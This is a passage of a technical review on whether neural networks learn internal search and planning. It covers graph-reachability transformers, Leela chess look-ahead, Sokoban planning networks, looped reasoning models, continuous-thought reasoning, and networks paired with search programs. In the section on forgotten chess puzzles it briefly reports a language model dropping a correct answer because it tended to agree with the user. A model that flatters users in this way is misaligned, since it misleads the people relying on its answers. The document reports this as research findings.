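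Causal scrubbing is stricter because it starts from a claim about what an activation represents. If the activation represents only "the bathroom is beyond the garden", researchers can replace it with the corresponding activation from any other map where that is true, and the network should still answer correctly.

Saparov and colleagues developed a way to trace the whole computation for one input. Their method changes each attention weight in turn, first to zero and then to a large value, and marks the weight as important if the network's answer or a later important operation changes enough. The large values are necessary because some tokens attended strongly to every token except one, and that exception carried the information. For each important operation, the method then renames a vertex in the input, or erases the position of a token, to find which facts the operation depends on. Finally,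 it links the operations from the first layer to the last and discards those it cannot connect to the answer.

The result is a computation graph, a diagram of which information moved where. Researchers can draw it without guessing which algorithm the network uses, but they need a guess to recognize an algorithm in it. The number of forward passes grows at least with the square of the input's length, so the method suits only small networks.

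### Merging sets of reachable vertices

Saparov and colleagues applied the method to the six-layer transformers they had trained to find the next step in one pass. They expected the token for each vertex to store a set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, attention would copy in the set of a vertex at the edge of the current set, and the token would then hold both sets combined.

In their example, the start is vertex 1 and the goal is vertex 9. By the third layer, the token for vertex 1 already records that vertex 3 is reachable, and the token for vertex 3 records that vertex 5 is. The layer merges the two sets, so the fourth layer receives a token for vertex 1 that includes vertex 5. If the route is a straight chain from 1 to 9, the full sequence is:

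| Layer | Set at vertex 1 | Set it copies in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, from vertex 2 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 2–3, from vertex 2 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 1–3 | 3–5, from vertex 3 | 1–5 |
| 4 | 1–5 | 5–9, from vertex 5 | 1–9 |

The tokens for vertices 3 and 5 must have built their own sets in the meantime. This is the same doubling that the proofs use. The network can also run the process in reverse, storing for each vertex the vertices that can reach it.

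The researchers reconstructed the computation for 2,000 new inputs, 100 for each look-ahead. They counted an input as explained if, for every vertex on the correct route, an unbroken series of merges carried its information from the first layer to the final token. Path merging explained almost all the inputs in the trained networks. The method did not find the algorithm in an untrained network, so it does not simply detect merges everywhere.

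However, the test checks only the vertices on the correct route, whereas the hypothesis is that the network builds sets for every vertex, including those on wrong branches. It probably does, since the early layers can hardly distinguish the correct branch from the others, but the test does not establish this. Saparov and colleagues also allow that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging on some inputs.

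The computation graphs also help explain why these networks failed on longer problems. At the rate in the table, six layers would cover 32 edges, but no problem in the training data needed more than 20. Training therefore didn't require the network to merge the largest sets available, and many of its merges used smaller ones. A network trained on look-aheads up to 12 could learn merges that were sufficient for 12, and happened to work up to 14, without learning to double the number of edges it covered at every layer.

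### Working backwards through a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a related mechanism in a six-layer text-generating transformer with 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt listed the edges of a tree with 16 vertices, each with at most two children, then the goal, which was one of the leaves, and then the root. The network had to write the path from root to goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones.

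The first layer copies the source of each edge into the token for its target. After this layer, a probe could read the complete edge from the target's token almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 1.00, up from 0.11 before it. The same layer copies the goal into the final token. Each later layer finds the edge that leads to the most recently copied vertex and copies that edge's source into the final token. If the path is A → B → C → goal, the second layer adds C, the third adds B, and the fourth adds A. Five layers are available for this, so the network can trace a path back five edges from the goal.

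Causal scrubbing supports this account. If the fourth layer writes the vertex three edges above the goal, swapping its output between any two trees with the same vertex in that place should not affect the network's performance. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps in each layer, and the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

To find longer paths, the network also climbs from other vertices at the same time and stores these partial paths at tokens with no other remaining use, such as commas. If the final token holds B → C → goal and a comma holds A → E → B, a later layer can join them at B. Patching these storage tokens had no effect on paths of up to four edges, almost none on paths of five, and a substantial effect on longer paths.

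The last two layers also apply a rule of thumb, raising the scores of the current vertex's children and lowering the scores of leaves. A leaf that is not the goal is a dead end, so this rule removes some wrong moves without finding the right one. It works well on long paths because a 16-vertex tree with a long path has few other branches.

Backward chaining is a real algorithm, but it avoids most of the search. Every vertex in a tree has only one parent, so a network that works back from the goal never has to choose between paths. The same is true of path-star graphs, but the trees here had paths of many lengths, and the short ones may have provided the easier practice problems that Frydenlund found so important. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that listed the edges from the leaves upwards, though they saw signs of similar mechanisms with other orders.

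### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers built both of those tasks to study path finding, whereas people use the chess engine Leela Chess Zero for its playing strength. The engine normally combines a tree-search program with a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removes the search program and studies only the part of the network that proposes moves. This part is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It reads the board as 64 tokens, one for each square, and chooses a move in a single pass. Its training targets came from tree searches by an earlier version of the engine, so it learned from the results of a built-in search without having one itself.

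Many chess positions need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those a weaker network could solve. They also removed those Leela failed to solve, which left about 22,500. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move to h4 is the third move, counting each player's turn as one move.

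For patching, they changed one detail of each position in a way that greatly altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. In the example, the change was on h6, and patching had the largest effect there in the early layers, on h4 in the middle layers and on g6 in the late ones. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For the most influential of the 61 remaining squares, chosen separately for each puzzle, the average reduction was only 0.55.

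One attention head in a late layer often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the attention weight connecting these two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. A probe given the first move's square predicted the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on an untrained network.

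These results show that Leela's choice depends on a move it has not yet made. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether it compares lines of play. The filtering also favoured puzzles in which the opponent replies on the square where the first piece has just landed, usually by capturing it. These made up 83 per cent of the puzzles, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tests directly whether Leela compares alternative lines of play. It uses 609 positions in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines. The effects were, however, smaller than in puzzles with a single good line.

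Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. The traces weaken with distance, and the seventh move seems to be near the limit. The mechanism depends on the pattern of squares. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures on the square of the previous move, and it matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Another head matters more when the line does not end in checkmate. The same patterns have similar effects early and late in a line, which suggests a reusable procedure. However, a collection of specialized rules would also depend this much on particular situations.

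### Finding the right move and not playing it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the analysis on puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They decoded the activations after each layer as if it were the last, which gives the move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many failed puzzles, the move decoded from a middle layer was correct, but a later layer replaced it. They call these forgotten puzzles and found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles under the same selection rules.

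Look-ahead appeared to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was unusually important again, and a probe decoded the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those need only two moves by the winning side.

The correct move was a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe moves. When they shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network failed 129 puzzles it had solved before.

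The training objective did not cause these mistakes, because the tree search that produces Leela's training targets gave the correct move 93 per cent of its visits on average in these positions. The preference for safe play presumably helps in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it does harm. Look-ahead is therefore one of several influences on this network's choice of move, and a learned preference can outweigh it, whereas a conventional search program that finds a forced checkmate will play it.

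### Plans in a Sokoban network

The fullest account of learned planning comes from work on a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle on which Searchformer was trained. The network takes in a series of boards and outputs a move for each. Before each move, it applies its three layers three times, and each repetition is called a tick. Its hidden state is a grid with one cell for each square of the board. The network learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes on targets and a small penalty for every step. Its designers gave it no search procedure, no model of the rules and no solved examples.

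Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each probe read only the cell for that square and had just 160 parameters, yet it did far better than a probe that read the board. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows.

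The routes also changed from tick to tick. Several grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the network first laid out a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues made 400 levels by varying 50 designs. Each level had a short and a long solution. They added the probes' vectors to the activations to erase the short route and suggest the first step of the long one. Depending on the layer, the player took the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. With vectors from untrained probes, the success rate was at most 34 per cent.

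Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar interventions on hard levels from a standard collection. Editing a box's planned direction changed what happened in 49 per cent of cases, compared with only 7 per cent for the player's planned direction, so the network's plan is evidently mostly about boxes. Their probe could predict over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance.

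They were less sure about search, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that this network does not do this. They found no representation of a plan's value, and the extra time a level required did not match the number of positions A* examined.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a second study by the same group, found that probes were unnecessary because individual numbers in each cell correspond directly to plans. Each cell holds 96 of these numbers across the three layers, and 59 carry information about future paths. A high value for "box, right" on a square means that a box there will go right. When the researchers erased the memory of those 59, the success rate fell by 58 per cent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 11 per cent, while erasing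 a random 37 of the 59 path numbers reduced it by 41 per cent.

They could then read the planning procedure from the network's weights. Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two squares right, and nothing is in the way:

```
box   .   .
 .    .   .
 .    .   target
```

The first layers mark a few squares next to the box and the target. At each tick, one set of weights extends these marks in a straight line, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, and a weaker set lets them turn a corner. This produces two routes, one going down then right and the other going right then down. On the box's square, "down" and "right" suppress each other, and whichever is slightly stronger soon shuts off the other. Removing the weights that connect the two directions left both routes active.

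The network handles dead ends in a similar way. A wall produces a negative value, and the weights that extend a path carry this value back along it. The last few steps disappear, and another route can take over. The researchers describe this as a form of backtracking, although the network does not return to an earlier position as depth-first search does. They found the main components in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

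This account may explain why the earlier study found no sign of search. The network doesn't assign one overall value to each plan, because the strength of a path is spread over the squares it crosses. It also extends many paths in parallel, while A* examines one position at a time, so there is little reason to expect their workloads to match.

However, the evaluation is crude because the path values leave out the small penalty the player receives for each step. The network usually chooses a short route only because the route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

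### More time and larger boards

Extra computation improves the Sokoban network's plans. Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 additional ticks, and the plan they decoded became steadily more accurate. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent, though the rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. The extra time mainly prevented hasty first pushes that would have made a level unsolvable.

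The network also learned to give itself more time to plan. Early in a level, the player often walks in a circle without touching a box, which reduces its reward and makes no progress. The network's plan was worse than usual when these circles began and improved faster than usual during them. Making the player stand still for the first six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles.

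The network trained on 10 by 10 boards with four boxes. To test it on larger boards, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had to replace its output stage, which accepts only one board size. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger. It also solved simple zigzag corridors up to size 15, but none of size 16 or above, however much computation time it had. The later study suggests that it failed because longer paths were unstable. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 kept these paths stable, and the network then solved a 40 by 40 level.

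### Search or rules of thumb

Learned heuristics that happen to reach a few steps ahead could also explain all these measurements. Cruz concedes that his results cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The short horizon does not settle the dispute. A chess program that examines every line to a depth of four moves is searching, and a network with a fixed number of layers has to stop somewhere. The way it reaches its choice is better evidence. A heuristic goes from features of the current position to a move, so it needs no record of rival continuations and has nothing to discard when one of them fails. It tends to break down when the problems no longer resemble those in training, and there is no particular reason for it to improve with time. General search should differ on all four points:

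| Network | Evaluates alternatives | Drops failed ones | Handles unfamiliar problems | Improves with more computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path merging in graphs | Probably, through sets for all branches | In effect, since a dead end's set lacks the goal | New graphs, but only slightly longer look-aheads | Depth is fixed |
| Backward chaining in trees | Hardly, since each vertex has one parent | Only by the rule about leaves | New trees of the same size | Depth is fixed |
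| Chess network | Some evidence, with two good lines | Not shown | New puzzles, but habits can override the solution | Depth is fixed |
| Sokoban network | Yes, though crudely | Yes | Some larger boards, after modification | Yes, up to a point |

The heuristic interpretation fits the chess network best. Its look-ahead is real, but it varies with the type of position and competes with a preference for safety. The interpretation is much less plausible for path merging, because no simple feature of a shuffled list of edges shows which branch leads to a goal 20 steps away. The path-merging network lacks generality, though, since it learned merges no larger than its training problems required.

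The Sokoban network has all four marks to some degree, and it is the best evidence here against the 2015 suggestion. It also had less help than the others, because it was trained without correct next steps or the results of a search program. But people chose a design that suits the puzzle. The network's cells line up with the squares of the board, and every cell updates from its neighbours by the same rule, much as a box can only move to a neighbouring square. The network never had to reconstruct the board from a list of edges, the step at which Frydenlund's small transformers failed. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

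### Evidence from language models

No comparably complete account exists for a large language model. Saparov and colleagues cite evidence that such models perform shallow searches within a forward pass, but part of that evidence concerns recalling two linked facts, which involves following a chain with no alternatives to examine. Jenner and colleagues mention a study that partly decoded a language model's later words from its earlier activations. The study did not focus on whether those activations influence the model's next word, which is the usual weakness of probing.

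Researchers have traced more of the internal computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues point out that those explanations hold only for the prompt examined, whereas an explanation based on the weights applies to every input. However, the weight-based explanation is of a small network, the Sokoban one, which has about 1.3 million parameters.

The forgotten chess puzzles have parallels in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite experiments in which a correct answer could be read from the middle layers but disappeared in the late ones. This happened in one case because the prompt contained false examples, and in another because the model tended to agree with the user. A wrong answer from a language model is therefore weak evidence that its activations never contained the right one.

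## Networks that repeat their layers, and networks joined to a search program

The Sokoban network runs its layers three times before each move, and extra repetitions improved its plans. An ordinary transformer cannot spend longer on a harder problem in this way. Researchers have tried to get around this limit by repeating a network's layers, letting a language model feed vectors back into itself, and connecting a network to a conventional search program. All three methods allow more time to compute, but only the search program also supplies a rule for what to examine next.

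### One block of layers, used many times

A looped transformer, such as the Universal Transformer, feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block:

*h*ₖ₊₁ = *F*(*h*ₖ, *x*)

Here *x* is the problem and *h*ₖ is the network's state after *k* repetitions. Eight layers repeated 16 times give 128 layers of computation.

Repeating layers is appealing partly because, by the depth theorems, reachability needs more layers as the graph grows. A loop might also help a network generalize, because the network only has to learn one step that stays useful when repeated. The six-layer path-merging transformer had to learn its merges separately in each layer.

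Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, looped two four-layer transformers with 27 million parameters in total. One has a state *a* that changes often, and the other has a state *b* that changes less often:

*a* ← *F*(*a* + *b* + *x*), twice

*b* ← *G*(*a* + *b*), once

The network goes through this cycle twice, which takes 24 layers, and then reads a complete answer from *b*. Wang and colleagues call this a segment. During training, they compare the answer after each segment with the correct one and adjust the weights. The next segment continues from the states the last one reached. The network can run up to 16 segments, so the computation can be up to 384 layers deep.

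Another output estimates whether to stop or continue, with a reward of one for stopping on a correct answer. This mostly saves training time, because the program can move on to a new puzzle once the network has solved the current one. On Sudoku, training took fewer than two segments per puzzle on average. The network still runs all 16 segments at test time, so the published scores do not depend on this output.

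### Hard Sudoku and large mazes

The two main tests were chosen because solving them should require search. In Sudoku-Extreme, a good conventional solver has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle. Maze-Hard consists of 30 by 30 mazes with shortest paths of more than 110 steps. Each training set had 1,000 puzzles with their solutions but no intermediate steps.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved 55.0 per cent of new Sudoku puzzles and 74.5 per cent of new mazes. A transformer of the same size that answered in one pass solved none of the puzzles or mazes.

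The paper's abstract describes these results as nearly perfect with only 1,000 examples, which is misleading for Sudoku. The near-perfect Sudoku result came from training on 3.8 million puzzles. Even the 1,000-puzzle set was effectively larger, because renaming digits and rearranging rows and columns turned each puzzle into about 1,000 variants.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design to a single network with two layers. Her Tiny Recursive Model keeps a current answer *y* and a set of working notes *z*:

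*z* ← *F*(*x* + *y* + *z*), six times

*y* ← *F*(*y* + *z*), once

It repeats this three times before each correction during training, and makes up to 16 of these improvement steps. Halting is also simpler, because the network only estimates the probability that its current answer is correct.

The version that did best on Sudoku solved 87.4 per cent of the puzzles with 5 million parameters. Training took less than 36 hours on one graphics processor. But that version replaces attention with a fixed pattern of connections between cells, and it solved no mazes. A version with attention solved 85.3 per cent of the mazes but only 74.7 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles. The maze comparison with the older model is slightly unfair because Jolicoeur-Martineau trained on rotated and reflected copies of each maze, whereas Wang and colleagues used only the originals.

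### Which parts account for the gains

Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part of her model at a time and measured accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme:

| Version | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for *y* and *z* | 82.4 |
| Four layers, half as many updates of *z* | 79.5 |
| Fewer repetitions in each improvement step | 73.7 |
| One state instead of *y* and *z* | 71.9 |
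| Training signal through only the last two updates | 56.5 |

The last row shows the largest effect, a gain of 31 percentage points in accuracy from tracing errors back through all seven updates in a round. Training normally traces an error back through every operation that contributed to it, to work out how to change the weights. Wang and colleagues had traced it through only the last update of each state to save memory. They justified this with a theorem about loops that have settled into a fixed state, but Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that Wang and colleagues' own measurements show the loop had not settled.

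Accuracy peaked at 42 layers per improvement step, counting repeats, and was slightly lower at 72 and 84. Adding layers with new weights also made the model worse, probably because it overfitted the 1,000 training puzzles.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on a different benchmark. In an ARC-AGI task, the solver works out a rule from two or three pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. The model scored 32 per cent on hidden tasks, compared with the 41 per cent its designers had reported on public ones. Replacing its two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. Going from one segment to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it.

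Most of that gain came from using segments in training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but given only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. The loop evidently helped mostly by leading training to better weights, not by letting the network search longer when it answers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the smaller model, which reached most of its final accuracy at the first step. A vote over 1,000 altered versions of each task added another 11 points.

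These findings only partly apply to Sudoku. Wang and colleagues found that extra segments hardly helped on ARC-AGI, where solutions usually take only a few transformations, but did help on Sudoku. A model trained with at most eight segments solved more Sudoku puzzles when they ran it for 16. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five architectures and found that the three looped ones, including a Universal Transformer, kept improving their answers over 16 steps, while the other two did not. The two-speed design therefore seems to matter little on any of these tasks, but repeating the layers at test time improves results on Sudoku.

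### Searching, or settling on an answer

It is less clear what that work consists of. Wang and colleagues decoded the model's provisional answers as it ran. In mazes, it seemed to mark several routes at once and then remove the blocked ones. In Sudoku, it filled in digits, ran into contradictions and changed the digits, which the researchers thought looked like depth-first search with backtracking. But a network that repeatedly corrects a whole grid would also change its digits, even if it kept no record of which alternatives it had tried.

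*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) favours a different description, in which the loop moves the network's state towards an attractor, a state that further repetition barely changes. Some attractors are correct solutions, but others are wrong answers where the network gets stuck, whereas a depth-first search would leave a wrong answer as soon as it found a contradiction. The study also found that when the model solves a maze, it nearly always does so in the first few segments. Each segment has 24 layers and the paths are over 110 steps long, so a model that finishes this early cannot be extending a single route by one square per layer. It may be joining pieces of the path, as the path-merging transformers did, or filling in dead ends throughout the maze at once.

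Several successors from 2026 try to improve on this settling process. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes one group that trains networks so that correct solutions become attractors, and work by Dillon that uses the time a network takes to halt as a sign of confidence. Running several networks and keeping the answer from the first to halt solved 97 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme, and a single network with four parallel states solved 96.9 per cent. Starting several attempts and selecting one is a small amount of built-in search, although the program that does this has no Sudoku-specific rules built in.

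*Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) adds randomness so that one network can follow several lines of computation. It also concludes that models which answer in a single pass cannot solve these tasks "regardless of capacity". The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because the single-pass model that failed was trained on only 1,000 base puzzles. Wang and colleagues trained a single-pass transformer on the set of 3.8 million puzzles, and it scored 16.9 per cent, which is poor but above zero.

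Larger puzzles test whether a network has learned a general procedure. The two original models cannot attempt larger Sudoku puzzles because they learn a separate vector for each digit from 1 to 9, and a 16 by 16 puzzle needs 16 symbols. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) removes this obstacle by treating all symbols alike, so that renaming the digits in a puzzle renames them in the same way in the answer. After training only on 9 by 9 puzzles, the model could generalize to larger grids. As with the Sokoban network, people had to change the architecture before the learned procedure could transfer.

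Looped networks contradict the 2015 suggestion for these puzzles. The designer supplies the loop, and perhaps a stopping rule, but no rule for trying alternatives. But the loop in the tested system stops after 16 steps, so the theorems about fixed depth still apply to it.

### Feeding back vectors instead of words

A language model that writes its reasoning has to reduce its state to a single word after each forward pass, so if three next steps look promising, it can name only one of them. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduces a method called Coconut that removes this restriction. It uses the vector from the model's last layer as the next input, without turning it into a word. After a set number of these vectors, called continuous thoughts, the model goes back to writing.

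Such a vector can hold several places at once. Take a directed version of the office map, with an attic that leads to the kitchen but that nothing leads to:

```
office → hallway        garden → bathroom
office → kitchen        garden → bedroom
office → garden         attic  → kitchen
```

The question is which of two rooms, the bathroom or the attic, one can reach from the office. Give each room a vector of length one, at right angles to all the others, and write these vectors as the rooms' names. The continuous thoughts are then

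*t*₀ = office

*t*₁ = ½ (office + hallway + kitchen + garden)

*t*₂ = (1/√6) (office + hallway + kitchen + garden + bathroom + bedroom)

The factors ½ and 1/√6 keep the length at one. To answer, the model takes the dot product of *t*₂ with each candidate. It gets about 0.41 for the bathroom and 0 for the attic, so it chooses the bathroom. This is breadth-first search, with all the reached rooms stored in one vector.

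In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove that a two-layer transformer can do this. The first layer copies the source and target of each edge into a marker token that follows the edge. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose source it already contains and adds the targets. A final operation removes small errors and makes the weights equal again. The transformer needs at most *D* thoughts, where *D* is the longest distance between any two connected vertices.

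They contrast this with the best result they knew for a fixed-depth transformer that writes words, which needed on the order of *n*² steps for *n* vertices. Nobody had proved that written search needs so many steps, and Zhu and colleagues list such a proof as future work. The depth-first traces of Ma and Sojoudi enter and leave each vertex at most once, so they need at most about 2*n* tokens. This makes the contrast weaker, but a real advantage remains on graphs with many short branches, where *D* is much smaller than *n*.

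The vector must be wider to hold more places. The construction uses a separate coordinate for each word in the vocabulary. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable, because a record of which of *n* vertices the search has reached contains *n* bits of information.

### Whether trained models use the vectors

The first experiments used ProsQA, a set of questions such as whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple, given a list of statements like "every dax is a wug". The statements form a directed graph, and the correct answer is up to six steps away. Coconut starts from ordinary training on written solutions, then replaces one more written step with a vector at each stage. These are the results for GPT-2:

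| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 76.1 |
| Stages, with a fixed filler token in place of each vector | 96.6 |
| Stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 95.5 |

Nearly all the improvement to 97.0 per cent came from removing the written steps gradually. The original paper attributed the result to a breadth-first search in the vectors, but a meaningless filler token works almost as well in the paper's own table, which suggests otherwise. The written solutions contained only the correct path, so the vectors were not compared with written search.

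Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested the vectors more directly. They trained GPT-2 and three newer models with Coconut, then deleted the continuous thoughts at test time. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. When they decoded the thoughts, the final answer was already the most likely word at the first step. The models had found the answer while reading the question and only passed it from step to step.

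Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call this a shortcut, but it might equally be an internal search that fits in one pass, since GPT-2 has 12 layers and the paths are short. They acknowledge that they did not investigate whether the models had learned to carry out the steps within their layers.

Small models trained from scratch behave differently. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a simplified ProsQA, and it answered nearly every question correctly, while a 12-layer transformer with written steps reached 83 per cent. The two-layer model's thoughts resembled the construction in the proof. They were more similar to the vectors of reachable vertices than to those of other vertices, and most similar to those of vertices at the edge of the search. This held even when the training target at each stage was a random vertex at that distance instead of the one on the correct path.

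Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the same kind of mixture in models they trained from scratch. Deleting the thoughts reduced a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. Guessing between two answers would give 50, so the deletion must also have disrupted the model's output in other ways, and the drop alone does not show how much search was lost. Width mattered more than depth, as the storage argument would suggest. With about 15 million parameters each, a model with two wide layers scored 96.0 per cent and one with 12 narrow layers scored 72.4.

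They attribute the difference between the two kinds of model to pretraining. Training on next-word prediction makes a language model settle on one word in its last layers, which also produce the vector. When they fed an even mixture of several words' vectors to a pretrained model, the mixture was gone by the last layers, but an untrained model preserved it.

*Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) reports a proof that training can produce the kind of search Zhu and colleagues described. Continuous thoughts can therefore represent a parallel search, and small networks can learn one when nothing else in their training discourages it. So far, there is little evidence that pretrained language models learn to search this way.

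### Adding a tree search to a chess network

In chess, researchers can measure how much a search program adds to a network, because the same network can play with or without one. The usual program is Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of positions by running many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

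until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability the network gave the move at first sight, *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and *n* is the number that chose this move. The constant *c* determines how much the program explores. The network then estimates who will win from the new position, and the program updates the averages along the way back.

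Suppose *c* is 1 and nine simulations have passed through a position. The engine tried a capture in eight of them, with *Q* = 0.55 and *P* = 0.6, and a quiet move in one, with *Q* = 0.50 and *P* = 0.3. The capture scores 0.55 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.75 and the quiet move scores 0.50 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.95, so the engine tries the quiet move next, although its results so far are worse. After the last simulation, the engine usually plays the move it tried most often.

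According to Sandmann and colleagues, Leela's network is trained to predict how often Leela's search tried each move and who won the game. As the network improves, it guides the search more effectively.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess without tree search. Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, supplied 15 billion training examples by estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games. During a game, the program's code lists the legal moves, the transformer rates each one, and the code plays the move with the highest rating. The code does not examine the opponent's possible replies.

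They ran a tournament among the engines. A player rated *d* Elo points above its opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a player 400 points ahead should score about 91 per cent.

| Player | Tree search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero, win estimates only | no | 1992 | 82.0 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6 |
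| Leela, win estimates only | no | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | yes | 2711 | 99.8 |

The pairs of rows for Leela and AlphaZero are the most informative, because the two rows in each pair use the same weights. Adding 400 simulations raised Leela by 440 points and AlphaZero by 478. The transformer finished 412 points behind Stockfish, the engine that supplied its training data, so it had learned much but not all of what Stockfish's search finds. A smaller version of the model stopped improving beyond about 16 layers, so greater depth alone may not close the gap.

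Ruoss and colleagues also report a rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The same model reached only 2299 against other programs there, possibly because programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than people do. The games also involved some search by Stockfish. The transformer sometimes played aimlessly when several moves were winning, so if it scored all of its top five moves above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them.

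Networks without search have since become stronger. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces a transformer with 191 million parameters that was trained to imitate Leela and whose attention accounts for the geometry of the board. An engine that combined this network with Leela's tree search won tournaments that included Stockfish, so the better network did not make search redundant.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) gives two reasons why such networks may fall short of what is possible without search. The number of times a search tries a move is only a rough guide to which move is best for a player who cannot search. The training games also come from a stronger player, so they contain few of the positions that the weaker network reaches in its own play. Training a network on its own games avoids both problems. Part of the gap in the table could therefore come from the training method rather than the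 lack of search.

Even so, search can give a very large advantage when it has enough time. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network with only 6.3 million parameters, trained from scratch in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Its rating was 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The weights were the same in both cases, so the extra 1,593 points came from computation during the game.

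### Handing the problem to a planner

A search program for chess can rely on exact rules. Most questions people put to a language model come in ordinary prose, so someone or something has to translate them first. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, let the language model do the translation. PDDL is a formal language for planning problems. In simplified form, the question about the bathroom would look like this:

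```
action   go from A to B
needs    at A, link from A to B
result   at B, no longer at A
start    at office
goal     at bathroom
```

A conventional planner then searches for a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal. If a checking program finds a mistake in the translation, the system calls further copies of the language model to repair it in up to four rounds, for instance by correcting the syntax or looking for missing constraints. Finally, the model turns the plan back into prose.

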